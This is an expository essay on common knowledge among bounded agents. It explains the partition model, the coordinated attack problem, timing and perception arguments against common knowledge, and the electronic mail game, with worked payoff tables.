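# Common knowledge among bounded agents, and cooperation by mutual proof

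## What is common knowledge, and what does it require?

In philosophy, logic, economics and computer science, a fact is common knowledge within a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The everyday phrase means something weaker. The contents of an encyclopedia are common knowledge in the everyday sense, though few readers know which other readers know them.

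The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student arrives knowing this, but each may think she is the only one who knows. The students have mutual knowledge, which requires only that everyone in the group know the fact, whether or not they know that the others know it. Then one student says aloud that the instructor told her he will be late again. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but the remark turns their mutual knowledge into common knowledge, because each student now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on for any number of steps.

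David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), though Morris Friedell had worked out a mathematical treatment two years earlier. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer and the game theorist Robert Aumann each developed their own definitions in the 1970s, and computer scientists began studying the subject in the 1980s to learn what the machines in a network could know about one another.

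A public announcement can change what people do even when it tells them only what they already know. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse a well-known puzzle that shows how. In a group of children, only Alice and Bob have muddy foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are. The first time, all the children answer no. Alice now reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes to the second question. Without the announcement, neither could have worked this out, even though both could already see that at least one child was muddy. Before their father spoke, Alice thought she might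 be clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud, so she did not know that Bob knew there was any. Telling each child privately would not have helped. With k muddy children, the group starts with k − 1 levels of knowledge and needs k.

### Three definitions

Logicians write Kᵢφ for "agent i knows φ", and Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ", which is just the conjunction of Kᵢφ over all the members. Putting one E in front of another gives EEφ, or E²φ: everyone knows that everyone knows φ. Common knowledge, Cφ, is then the infinite conjunction

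Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and so on.

Schiffer used this definition, which is the closest to the informal idea. It is also awkward, because nobody can check an infinite list one item at a time.

The infinite list has a finite replacement in the form of a fixed point, which is a statement equivalent to a condition that mentions the statement itself. Consider a statement X that satisfies

X ↔ E(φ and X).

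X holds exactly when everyone knows both φ and X. If X holds, then everyone knows φ. Everyone also knows X, and since X implies that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ. Repeating this step derives every level of the list from one circular condition. The condition can have more than one solution. A contradiction is always a solution, because nobody can know a contradiction and so both sides are false. Common knowledge is therefore the greatest fixed point, the solution that holds whenever any other solution does.

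Another approach starts from the situation the group is in. A public event is one that cannot occur without everyone knowing that it has occurred. If P is a public event, then P implies EP, hence EEP, and so on. Whatever P implies is therefore common knowledge whenever P occurs, provided the members of the group draw the consequences. The student's remark is such an event, since nobody in the room could miss it or miss that the others had heard it. Lewis's own definition also starts from the situation. It requires a state of affairs that everyone has reason to believe holds, that gives everyone reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it too, and that indicates the fact in question. He added that the members must share standards of reasoning, so that each can expect the others to draw the conclusions she draws. Lewis wrote of reasons to believe where later authors write of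 knowledge, and this difference matters a good deal for how people come to have common knowledge.

The logician Jon Barwise argued in 1988 that no two of these three definitions are equivalent. He judged the fixed point to be the best analysis of common knowledge, and thought the shared situation more useful for understanding how people use it. Other authors have since proved that the infinite list and the fixed point coincide, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one such proof. The proof assumes that someone who knows each item on an infinite list also knows the whole list at once. This is true of an ideal reasoner, but a reasoner who knew each level separately and never put them together would satisfy the infinite-list definition without satisfying the fixed-point one. The definitions agree for the idealised agents of the next few pages, and differ only when the agents are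 less than ideal.

All of this may still miss the openness that people recognise in ordinary life. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, borrows two cases from the philosopher Jane Heal. Two friends at dinner hear a loud quarrel at the next table and exchange a grimace, so the quarrel is open between them. Later one of them drops a piece of potato and the other politely pretends not to have seen. Both know about the potato, but it is not open in the same way. To show that no finite number of levels of knowledge would create this openness, philosophers have built a series of cases in which a professor whispers to each of her students that she grew up in Maine. In one version she adds that she is telling nobody else. In the next she says that she has told everyone, but that only this student knows this. Each version adds a level of knowledge, but none feels like an announcement to the whole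 room.

Lederman doubts that these cases settle the matter, and his doubts seem fair. The whispers soon become so convoluted that the students might lose track of them, or not trust each other to keep track, and in either case they would never have had the extra level. Or the whispering may spoil the openness simply because it is so strange. The cases do make it plausible that one or two levels are too few. But the claim that people need the entire hierarchy is much stronger, and intuition about a four-hundredth whisper is poor evidence for it.

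### The partition model

Most economists use the model of common knowledge that Aumann (1976) introduced in *Agreeing to Disagree*. It starts with a set of states, each a complete description of one way things might be. An event is a set of states. Each agent's information divides the states into cells (a partition), and the agent cannot tell apart two states in the same cell. She knows an event at a given state if the whole cell containing that state lies inside the event.

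Suppose there are five states. Alice's cells are {1,2}, {3,4} and {5}, and Bob's are {1}, {2,3} and {4,5}. Let F be the event {1,2,3,4}. Alice knows F at states 1 to 4, because her cells {1,2} and {3,4} lie inside F. Bob knows F only at states 1, 2 and 3, because his cell {4,5} includes state 5, where F is false. So both know F at states 1, 2 and 3. Applying the same test to the event {1,2,3}, and then to each new event in turn, gives the higher levels of mutual knowledge.

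| Event | Alice knows it at | Bob knows it at | Everyone knows it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = {1,2,3,4} | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| EF = {1,2,3} | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| E²F = {1,2} | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E³F = {1} | nowhere | 1 | nowhere |

At state 1, everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows F. The fourth level fails, so F is not common knowledge there. At state 1 Alice cannot rule out state 2. At state 2 Bob could not rule out state 3, at state 3 Alice could not rule out state 4, and at state 4 Bob could not rule out state 5, where F is false. So at state 1, Alice does not know that Bob knows that Alice knows that Bob knows F.

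One state is reachable from another if a chain of overlapping cells, alternately Alice's and Bob's, connects them. Aumann proved that an event is common knowledge at a state exactly when it contains every state reachable from that state. Grouping mutually reachable states together gives a partition called the meet of the agents' partitions, and the public events are the cells of the meet and unions of those cells. In the example, every state is reachable from every other, so the meet has a single cell containing all five states. Alice and Bob therefore have common knowledge only that one of the five states obtains.

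If Bob can tell states 4 and 5 apart and nothing else changes, the chain from state 1 stops at 4, F becomes a public event, and F is common knowledge at state 1. At state 1, Bob knows exactly which state he is in and Alice considers only states 1 and 2 possible, so both have ruled out states 4 and 5. Yet whether they have common knowledge of F depends on whether Bob could tell those two states apart if one of them were actual. This is a large part of what makes common knowledge so demanding, and it is hard to see from the verbal definition.

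In a model with finitely many states, only finitely many levels of the definition need checking. As one goes up the levels, the set of states at which everyone has the required knowledge either shrinks or stays the same for good, and a finite set cannot shrink for ever. Koessler (2000), in *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors*, notes that in a model with m states nothing changes after level m. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, cite a similar result for systems of machines with finitely many internal states, and add that the proofs that common knowledge is impossible under unreliable communication also hold for such systems. The number of levels needed still grows with the size of the model. If the five-state chain is extended to a hundred states, with F false only at the last, Alice and Bob have ninety-eight levels of knowledge at state 1 without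 common knowledge.

Aumann built the model to prove a theorem about disagreement. If two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. It is not enough for each to know the other's probability. In his counterexample there are four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. One person's cells are {a,b} and {c,d}, the other's are {a,b,c} and {d}, and the event is {a,d}. At state a the first person's probability is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. But the second person thinks the state might be c, where the first would be unsure whether the second's figure was 1/3 or 1. So the second doesn't know that the first knows the second's figure, and this one missing level of knowledge is enough to let them disagree.

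### What the model takes for granted

Representing knowledge with a partition requires strong assumptions about the agents. In this model, whatever an agent knows is true. If she knows something, she knows that she knows it (positive introspection). If she does not know something, she knows that she does not (negative introspection). She also knows every logical consequence of what she knows (logical omniscience).

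All of these are doubtful for a bounded agent, meaning one with finite time, memory and depth of reasoning. When the agent is a program that searches for proofs, the bound is a finite proof budget, which is the maximum length of the proofs it searches for.

The assumption that whatever an agent knows is true is the least troublesome one for knowledge in the philosophical sense, which excludes false beliefs by definition. But agents act on what they think they know, and with limited time to check, they will sometimes be wrong. Koessler points out that the assumption is harder to defend when applied to what agents know about other people's knowledge. Dropping it and keeping the other assumptions gives a model of belief, in which everyone in a group may believe something, believe that everyone believes it, and so on at every level, even though it is false.

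Positive introspection is probably a modest assumption for one or two steps. Applied repeatedly, it implies that an agent who knows a fact also knows that she knows it, knows that she knows that, and so on without end, even if she is the only agent. But a person may have a fact available in memory without having formed any view about whether she knows it, let alone about whether she knows that she knows it.

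Negative introspection is the most demanding of the three. Suppose someone always notices an alarm when it rings but gives alarms no thought when it is silent. She thinks only ringing is possible while it rings, but rules nothing out while it is silent. These two sets of possibilities overlap but are not the same, so they are not the cells of a partition. When the alarm is silent, she does not know that it is ringing, and she does not know that she does not know. In *Ignoring Ignorance*, the game theorist Dov Samet showed that agents who are ignorant of their own ignorance do not in general have partitions, and that Aumann's theorem on disagreement extends beyond the partition case. Some results therefore still hold without negative introspection, but each has to be checked individually.

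The difficulty is greater for machines. Koessler reports a result by Hyun Song Shin and Timothy Williamson that the knowledge of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can satisfy the other assumptions but is inconsistent with negative introspection. Roughly, the reason may be that a program searching for a derivation of φ from what it knows can stop when it finds one, but has no such stopping point when it doesn't. Even after a million steps without success, a derivation may still turn up later, so the program cannot in general conclude that it does not know φ.

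Logical omniscience conflicts with any limit on computation. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that their model, a partition model applied to computers, assigns knowledge to a processor whether or not the processor could ever compute it. They defend this for impossibility proofs, because if processors could not carry out a task even with all the knowledge their full histories would support, they cannot carry it out with less. This defense does not extend to positive results, since a proof that ideal agents with common knowledge would act together tells us little about whether bounded agents could.

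Finally, the agents must know the model. Aumann noted that his argument assumes the partitions themselves are common knowledge. He held that this does not make the argument less general, because a complete description of a state already includes what each person has learned in it. This works as a definition, but it requires each state to include an enormous amount of detail. Koessler concludes that the assumptions are reasonable only for a "small world", one with so few possibilities that the agents can survey them all in advance and nothing can surprise them. The rules of a simple game describe something close to such a world.

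### Two games

Most of what follows needs only two such games. In the meeting game, two people each decide whether to go out or stay home. A player who stays home gets 0 whatever the other does. A player who goes out gets 1 if the other goes out too, and −2 if the other stays home. These payoffs come from the economist Stephen Morris, and Lederman uses them too. The first number in each box is the row player's payoff.

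| Meeting game | Go out | Stay home |
|---|---|---|
| **Go out** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Stay home** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. The meeting game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, both go out, and either would lose 1 by staying at home instead. In the other, both stay at home, and either would lose 2 by going out alone. Both players prefer to meet, so the obstacle is doubt about what the other will do. Alice should go out only if she is confident enough that Bob will. Bob's decision depends in the same way on his confidence that she will, and so on how confident he thinks she is. Common knowledge that both will go out would end this regress, but it is much harder to say whether anything weaker would be enough.

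The other game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player chooses to cooperate or defect.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In this game, defecting yields 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while cooperating yields 2 and −1. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would be better off if both cooperated. Alice would gain by defecting even if she were certain that Bob was about to cooperate. Knowledge of the other's choice, however many levels deep, cannot change this as long as the two choices are independent.

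## Can real agents ever have common knowledge?

Common knowledge can help people coordinate only if they can attain it, and there are several reasons to think they cannot. Messages get lost or arrive at uncertain times. People do not know exactly what others see, they are rarely certain of anything, and their minds are finite. The arguments from these facts differ a good deal in how much they prove.

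### Messages that may be lost

The best-known argument comes from the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978. Two generals, Alice and Bob, camp with their divisions on hilltops on either side of an enemy. They win if both attack at the same time, but if only one attacks, that division loses. They have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who normally takes an hour to cross the valley but may get lost or be captured. On the night in question, nothing goes wrong. How long does it take them to arrange an attack?

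Alice and Bob can never gain common knowledge of their plan by exchanging messages that might get lost. Suppose Alice sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. Alice does not know that it arrived, and she knows that Bob will not attack if he has heard nothing, so she needs a reply. Bob's reply arrives too, but he does not know this, and he knows that Alice will not attack without it, so he needs an acknowledgement. However many messages get through, the sender of the last one does not know that it arrived.

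Halpern and Moses prove that no other way of communicating would work for the generals either. They define a protocol as a rule that determines a general's next action from what that general has observed, sent and received so far. The first half of their proof shows that any protocol that guarantees a joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack. Suppose the generals have such a protocol, so that neither ever attacks unless the other attacks at the same moment.

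1. Suppose both are attacking. Consider any other situation that Alice cannot tell apart from this one, because she has sent and received the same messages and her clock shows the same time.
2. Her protocol depends only on these things, so she attacks in that situation too.
3. Since the protocol never lets one general attack alone, Bob also attacks in that situation.
4. So both generals attack in every situation that Alice considers possible, which means that Alice knows that both are attacking. Bob knows it for the same reason.
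5. Whenever both attack, then, everyone knows that both are attacking. This makes the joint attack a public event, and therefore common knowledge.

The generals could follow the protocol mechanically, without thinking about each other's knowledge, and its reliability alone would ensure that they had common knowledge when they attacked.

The second half shows that messages that may get lost cannot create common knowledge. When a group has common knowledge of something, every member knows that the group has it. So if Alice cannot tell two situations apart, a fact φ is common knowledge in both or in neither. The argument then compares a night on which some messages arrive with a silent night, which starts the same way but on which no message arrives.

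1. Take the last message to arrive before the time in question, and say that Bob received it.
2. No later message reached Alice, so she cannot tell this night apart from one on which that last message went astray.
3. φ is therefore common knowledge on this night exactly if it is common knowledge on the other night, when fewer messages arrived.
4. Repeat the argument with the last message to arrive on that other night, and so on. (If Alice received it, Bob is the one who cannot tell.) After finitely many steps no messages are left.

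So φ is common knowledge on the busy night only if it would also have been common knowledge at the same hour on the silent night. On the silent night the generals have no plan and do not attack, so a joint attack is not common knowledge. A joint attack is therefore not common knowledge on any night, and by the first half of the proof it never happens. Thus, under any protocol that prevents a general from attacking alone, neither general ever attacks.

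Each message that arrives adds a level of knowledge, so with enough deliveries the generals can reach any finite level. No finite level is enough to guarantee a joint attack, unlike in the muddy children puzzle, where some finite level was always enough. The theorem does allow some new common knowledge to arise without messages. If both generals can see the same clock, for example, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

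The theorem as stated assumes a channel that can fail. If the messenger were certain to arrive within a known time, Alice could rule out the possibility that her message was lost, and the proof would fail at the second step of its second half. Halpern and Moses show that the time limit is necessary, since the same result holds when every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long. To escape the theorem, the generals must be able to rule out failure in every situation they consider possible, in every situation they think the other might consider possible, and so on. Few real channels are that good, and even conversation across a table may not be. Given suitable odds of delivery, there is a protocol that makes a joint attack very likely, but whether the generals should settle for it is a separate question.

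### Messages that arrive at uncertain times

Even perfectly reliable delivery may not be enough to create common knowledge. Halpern and Moses describe a case in which a message from Alice to Bob always arrives, either at once or after a short fixed delay, say one second. Alice and Bob have common knowledge of these facts. The message has no timestamp.

Alice sends the message at second 0. Bob receives it at 0 or 1, and then knows that she has sent it. Alice cannot be sure that he has it until 1. Bob does not know when she sent it. As far as he knows, it reached him instantly, and Alice will need another second to be sure that he has it. So he has to wait one second after receiving the message before he knows that she knows he has it. Alice does not know when his wait began. It may have begun as late as 1, so she cannot be sure that it is over until 2. Each further "Alice knows that Bob knows"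 takes another second. After an hour they have 3,600 of these, and they will never have all of them.

The partition model also shows this. If the message arrives at second 1, Bob cannot tell whether Alice sent it at 0 and it took a second, or sent it at 1 and it arrived instantly. If she had sent it at 1, she could not tell whether it arrived at 1 or at 2. If it arrived at 2, Bob could not tell whether she had sent it at 1 or at 2. An hour after Alice sends the message, a chain of several thousand such links still leads to a situation in which she has not sent it yet.

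The difficulty comes from uncertainty about the delay, not from the delay itself. If the message always took exactly one second, Alice and Bob would have common knowledge after one second that she had sent it. The same is true if they share a clock and she writes in the message when she sent it, even though she still does not know whether it arrived instantly.

The example reflects a general fact, that everyone in a group must acquire common knowledge at the same instant. Suppose a group has common knowledge of φ now but did not have it a moment ago. Every member now knows that the group has it, and nobody could have known this a moment ago, because it was false. So what each member has observed must have changed at exactly the same time. Halpern and Moses prove that if there is any uncertainty about when the members of a system start up and how long their messages take, nothing can become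 common knowledge after the start. They add that this includes the muddy children, who may take in their father's words at slightly different moments. Strictly speaking, then, even his announcement does not produce common knowledge.

Economists have called this result a paradox because it is hard to believe that a few milliseconds could matter so much. One way to avoid it is to let Alice believe that they have common knowledge as soon as she sends the message, and to let Bob believe it as soon as he receives it. Alice's belief may be false for up to a second, but once Bob receives the message, they both hold the belief and it is true. This briefly gives up the requirement that whatever an agent knows is true, and two people who had to act during that second might fail to coordinate.

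In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) still require that what people know be true, but not that they know it at the same time. They tie each person's knowledge to an event that the person always notices, such as sending or receiving a message, and these events may happen at different times. Alice and Bob have common knowledge of a fact in this sense if Alice, when she sends a message, knows that Bob, when he receives it, will know that Alice, when she sent it, knew the fact, and so on for every level.

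Formally, the change is to the first step of the definition. In place of Kᵢφ, "i knows φ", Gonczarowski and Moses use a condition that can be written K*ᵢφ: the event chosen for i occurs at some time in the course of history, and whenever it occurs, i knows φ. E*φ means that K*ᵢφ holds for everyone in the group, and the new common knowledge is

C*φ = E*φ and E*E*φ and E*E*E*φ and so on.

C*φ still involves infinitely many levels of knowledge and is still the greatest fixed point of a circular condition. If nobody's knowledge changes over time, the old and new definitions are equivalent. But C*φ describes a whole course of history, so the agents need not all acquire common knowledge at the same instant.

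In the one-second case, let φ be "Alice sends the message at some time". If φ is true, the message is certain to arrive. Alice knows φ as she sends the message, and Bob knows φ as he receives it. So φ implies E*φ, and therefore E*E*φ, and so on up the list, just as with a public event. Alice and Bob have common knowledge of φ without any waiting. A note sent by carrier pigeon that takes seven or eight hours works equally well, provided the pigeon always arrives.

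That proviso is essential. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that sending a message creates common knowledge of its content, in their sense, if and only if the sending and the receiving co-occur: in every possible history, either both happen or neither does. In the original problem the messenger might not arrive, so the sending could happen without the receiving, and the new definition doesn't help the generals.

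It recovers much of what common knowledge is supposed to do. Aumann's theorem on disagreement still holds, but only for facts whose truth does not change over time. To see why the restriction is necessary, suppose Alice writes to Bob on a rainy Monday and he reads her letter on a sunny Tuesday. They could have common knowledge that she gives probability 1 to "it is raining today" when she writes and that he gives it probability 0 when he reads.

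The definition also explains some successful coordination. Suppose the generals want to attack at sundown and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, Alice learns that conditions are good and sends a messenger, who is certain to arrive but may take one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. They will not have common knowledge of the good conditions in the old sense before sundown, but Alice can safely prepare once she has sent the messenger, and Bob can safely prepare once the messenger arrives. Gonczarowski and Moses study a family of games like this one, in which a failed attack is infinitely bad. In the best equilibrium of each game, each player commits to the attack as soon as their own part of the new common knowledge holds.

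This seems to answer the timing argument for most practical purposes. If two people must act at exactly the same instant, they still need the old kind of common knowledge, by the first half of the proof about the generals. Most plans do not need such precision, and those that do usually rely on a shared clock.

### What the other person sees

Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, gives an argument that involves no messages or delays. Roman and Columba are perfect reasoners on a game show, where they can see each other's faces and the middle of the stage. The hosts bring out a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with one chosen at random from boats of different sizes. If the new mast is taller than 100 cm and both players press their buttons, each wins $1,000. Otherwise, anyone who pressed loses $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall. Everyone can see that it is taller than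 the first, and this seems as open between two people as any fact could be.

The same object does not look exactly the same to different people. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, he cannot rule out that it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. He also knows that if it looks 299 cm tall to her, she cannot rule out that it looks 298 cm tall to him. Roman knows that it does not look 298 cm tall to him, but he cannot rule out that Columba considers this possible. Repeating this reasoning leads down to 100 cm after two hundred steps. So Roman and Columba do not have common knowledge that the mast looks taller than 100 cm to either of them, and with some further plausible assumptions, they do not have common knowledge that it is taller than 100 cm.

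The argument works even though Roman and Columba reason perfectly and can know their own minds completely. An earlier argument of similar form, by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, does not allow such complete self-knowledge. Lederman's argument needs only a little ignorance about someone else's mind, which grows with each level. He concludes that a fact can be fully out in the open between people who do not have common knowledge of it, and he thinks a variant of the argument suggests that people never have common knowledge of anything.

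A defender of common knowledge has to reject one of the small steps, which is sometimes easy. Suppose that every boat in the array has a mast either under 100 cm or over 250 cm, and that no mast looks more than 50 cm taller or shorter than it is. A tall mast then looks at least 200 cm to both players, and a short one never looks more than 150 cm. So whenever the mast is tall, both players know it, which makes its being tall a public event. The step from 200 cm to 199 cm fails, because a player to whom the mast looks 200 cm tall can rule out that it looks 199 cm to the other.

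But this works only if the players already have common knowledge of the sizes of the boats and the limits of human eyesight. They cannot have acquired it by looking at the stage. Perhaps they have it because they grew up in the same community, which is how drivers are supposed to have common knowledge of what a red light means. Eyesight also probably has no strict limit of error, since people occasionally make very large errors about what they see.

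If the boats come in every size, the defender has to say that at some height Roman knows more about Columba's experience than seems possible. This is uncomfortable, but long chains of steps that each look harmless have misled people before. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet removing enough of them does not. The defender is in a similar position if they reject one of Lederman's steps but cannot say which. The comparison gives the defender only limited help, because the heap puzzle depends on a vague word, while things really do look different to different people. Lederman's argument is not conclusive, but it puts the burden of proof on those who think that common knowledge is ordinary.

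### The demand for certainty

A more general argument applies to doubt of any kind. If a group has common knowledge of something, every member knows that the group has it. So if any member has the slightest doubt about whether the group has common knowledge, the group does not have it. In practice there is always room for some doubt, because somebody may not have been listening, or may suspect that somebody else was not. It seems to follow that nobody ever has common knowledge.

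Common knowledge differs from ordinary knowledge in that another person's doubt can prevent it. If Alice wonders whether Bob has heard that the road is closed, Bob can still know that it is, but the two of them cannot have common knowledge of it, even if Alice's doubt is misplaced.

The weak point is the step from slight doubt to lack of knowledge. The step is valid in the partition model, where an agent knows only what is true in every state she cannot exclude. But in everyday life, people say they know where their car is even though they realise that someone might have stolen it. If people can know something despite a small chance of error, then Alice can know that she and Bob have common knowledge while admitting a small chance that they do not. Otherwise, hardly anyone knows anything about the outside world, and the problem is not specific to common knowledge.

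This is a good reply to the certainty argument, but it creates another problem. Halpern and Moses prove the theorem about the generals without relying on the partition model, for any kind of knowledge that meets two conditions: only truths can be known, and what an agent knows depends only on what she has observed. Suppose someone says that Alice knows her message will arrive because messengers nearly always get through. On the rare night when the messenger fails, Alice has observed the same things, so by the second condition she would "know" something false, which the first condition forbids. A defender must therefore say that Alice knows on the good night but not on the bad one, although she can't tell them apart. Many philosophers accept this about ordinary knowledge, but it is less attractive in an account of how people decide what to do, because Alice has to make the same decision on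 both nights.

Small doubts may also add up. Someone who is 99.9% sure of each of a thousand independent facts should be only about 37% sure that all of them are true. Anyone who claims that real agents can have common knowledge despite some doubt at each level has to explain why the doubt does not accumulate in this way. One way to make the idea precise is to replace knowledge with a high enough probability at every level, but this is a weaker condition than common knowledge.

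### Infinitely many beliefs

The oldest worry is that a finite mind cannot hold an infinite list. Lederman cites the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, who rejected common belief as a description of people's mental states because it would require an infinitely large mind. Lederman finds this objection weak, although he rejects common knowledge on other grounds. He points out that he knows, for every number n greater than zero, that there are not exactly n unicorns. Knowing these infinitely many things takes no special capacity, because they all follow from the fact that there are no unicorns.

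The fixed-point definition of common knowledge works the same way. Setting aside the problem of timing, Halpern and Moses say that after the announcement the muddy children enter a single state S, in which every child knows that someone is muddy and that they are all in S. From this one belief, a child can work out as many levels of knowledge as she needs.

A bounded agent will still run out of time or memory before working out the four-hundredth level. If believing something requires having worked it out, then no finite mind has common knowledge. But on that view, no finite mind knows everything it seems to know about unicorns either. The more serious limitation is that a finite mind can hold such a belief and be wrong. Alice may believe that she and Bob are both in state S when Bob was not listening. The fixed point shows how a finite mind could represent common knowledge, but it does not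 establish that two such minds are ever in the state they represent.

The finite-mind objection therefore defeats only the infinite list, and only if each item has to be a separate belief. The timing argument defeats only the definition that requires everyone to know at the same instant. The possibility of lost messages is more damaging, because it prevents communication from creating common knowledge under both that definition and Gonczarowski and Moses's, unless what people know can depend on more than what they have observed. Lederman's argument also applies to both definitions if its premises are true, since Roman and Columba are looking at a scene that does not change. The certainty argument defeats any version of common knowledge on which knowing something means having excluded every alternative, including the version in the partition model.

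## Is common knowledge needed for coordination?

The generals never attack, because they insist on a guarantee that neither will attack alone. People arranging to meet rarely demand such a guarantee. They accept some risk that the other person won't come if they think the plan is worth it.

### A plan that needs one message

Suppose Alice and Bob each get 1 if they meet, −2 for going out alone and 0 for staying home, as in the meeting game. They could meet in many places, and going to the wrong one counts as going out alone. Alice texts Bob that she will be at the harbour café at noon. One text in a hundred gets lost, and Bob sends no reply. Alice goes to the café, and Bob goes if he receives the text.

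They meet with probability 0.99, and otherwise Alice waits alone, so the plan is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.97 to her. Bob either meets her or stays at home, so it is worth 0.99 to him. Alice would get 0 by staying home, and Bob would give up a payoff of 1 by ignoring the text. If the text never reaches him, he does not know where to go. Neither can gain by changing only their own part, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium.

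Alice and Bob do not have common knowledge that they will meet, because Alice does not know that Bob received her text. But she is 99% sure that he did, and she could be much less sure and still have reason to go out. Suppose meeting Bob is worth 1 to her, staying home is worth 0, and going out alone is worth −c. If Bob joins her with probability p, the expected value of going out is p − c(1 − p), which is at least 0 when p is at least c/(1 + c). This is her risk threshold, the lowest probability of Bob joining her at which going out is at least as good as staying home. If c = 2, the threshold is 2/3.

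A lone attack would be far worse for a general than a wasted trip. Even so, if a message has a 1% chance of being lost, one message is enough unless a lone attack is more than 99 times as bad as victory is good. Alice could also send three messengers with the same message. If each fails independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million.

Even if a Nash equilibrium is stable only once both players expect it, they do not need common knowledge to expect the same one here, because Alice's text gives them that expectation. She has no reason to lie about her plans, since she gets 0 if she stays home, whatever Bob does. Lewis thought that the meanings of words are conventions and that conventions require common knowledge. Bob can still act on the text without being certain that Alice is honest or that she means what he would mean by "noon", because he only has to be more than two-thirds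 sure that he will find her at the meeting place.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game*, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1989), gives an example where common knowledge seems to be needed after all, even for players willing to take risks. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, uses a version by Morris with the payoffs of the meeting game.

A fair coin toss determines whether the café is open. If it is open, Alice and Bob play the meeting game. If it is closed, anyone who goes out gets −2, whether or not the other person does too. Only Alice learns whether it is open. When it is, her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's, and each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has the same small probability ε of getting lost, independently of the others, and the exchange ends with the first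 loss. If ε is 1%, the computers send an average of 100 messages when the café is open. Alice and Bob then each see how many messages their own computer has sent and decide whether to go out.

Suppose Alice's computer has sent at least one message and has received no answer to the last. There are two possible explanations. Her last message got lost, which has probability ε, or it arrived and Bob's confirmation got lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that it was her own message is therefore

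ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε).

This is always more than one half, because his message could be sent only after hers arrived. The same holds for Bob once his computer has sent a message. The rest of the argument proceeds by induction.

1. If Alice's computer has sent no messages, the café is closed, and she stays home.
2. If Bob's computer has sent none, either the café is closed or Alice's first message got lost. With ε at 1%, he is 99% sure that the café is closed, so he stays home.
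3. If Alice's computer has sent one message, that message probably got lost. In that case Bob's computer has sent none, and by step 2 he stays home. Her chance of meeting him is below one half even if he would go out in every other case. She needs 2/3, so she stays home.
4. If Bob's computer has sent one message, that message probably got lost. In that case Alice's computer has sent only one, and by step 3 she stays home. So Bob stays home too.

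The same reasoning applies to two messages, then three, and so on. Alice and Bob never meet, even if each computer has sent five hundred messages and both people are certain that the café is open, certain that the other is certain, and so on for hundreds of levels. If they could both see from their windows that the café was open, it would be an equilibrium for both to go out.

### Why more confirmations make things worse

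Alice and Bob met 99% of the time with one text and no reply. The electronic mail game adds only confirmations, which make the plan fail.

To see how, suppose the computers stop after a fixed number of messages even if none gets lost. Staying home is still an equilibrium, but there is now another in which the players sometimes meet. In this second equilibrium, described in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* (de Jaegher 2007), each player goes out only after receiving every message that could have reached them. With ε at 1%, their expected payoffs on a day when the café is open are as follows.

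| Most messages the computers can send in total | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| 3 | 0.951 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.941 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.359 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 |

Whoever sends the last permitted message expects no answer, so they remain 99% sure that it arrived when they hear nothing back. Whoever sent an earlier message does expect an answer, so their confidence falls below one half if none comes. Each extra confirmation helps its receiver, who can now stay home when it fails to arrive, but harms its sender, who now has to worry that it won't arrive. It also adds one more message that must get through before anyone goes out. With no limit, no message is the last, so neither player is ever 99% sure that an unanswered message arrived.

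Information cannot harm someone in this way if she is deciding alone, because she can always ignore it. But Alice cannot just ignore the confirmations, because Bob knows that she will see them and will want to stay home if none comes. If she could switch off her screen, and Bob knew it was off, they would be back to the plan worth 0.97 and 0.99.

### What the result depends on

The induction goes through only if a wasted trip loses more than 1 − ε, which is almost exactly the benefit of meeting. Suppose a wasted trip loses only 0.5, so that the risk threshold falls to 1/3. With ε at 1%, steps 1 and 2 still hold. At step 3, the chance that Alice's single message reached Bob is still a little under one half, but this is now above the threshold. If Bob goes out whenever he has received a message, going out is worth about 0.25 to her. Once Bob has received a message, he knows that Alice has sent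 one and will go. The induction therefore stops at step 3. It is an equilibrium for Alice to go out whenever she has sent a message and for Bob to go out whenever he has received one, and they then meet on 99% of open days.

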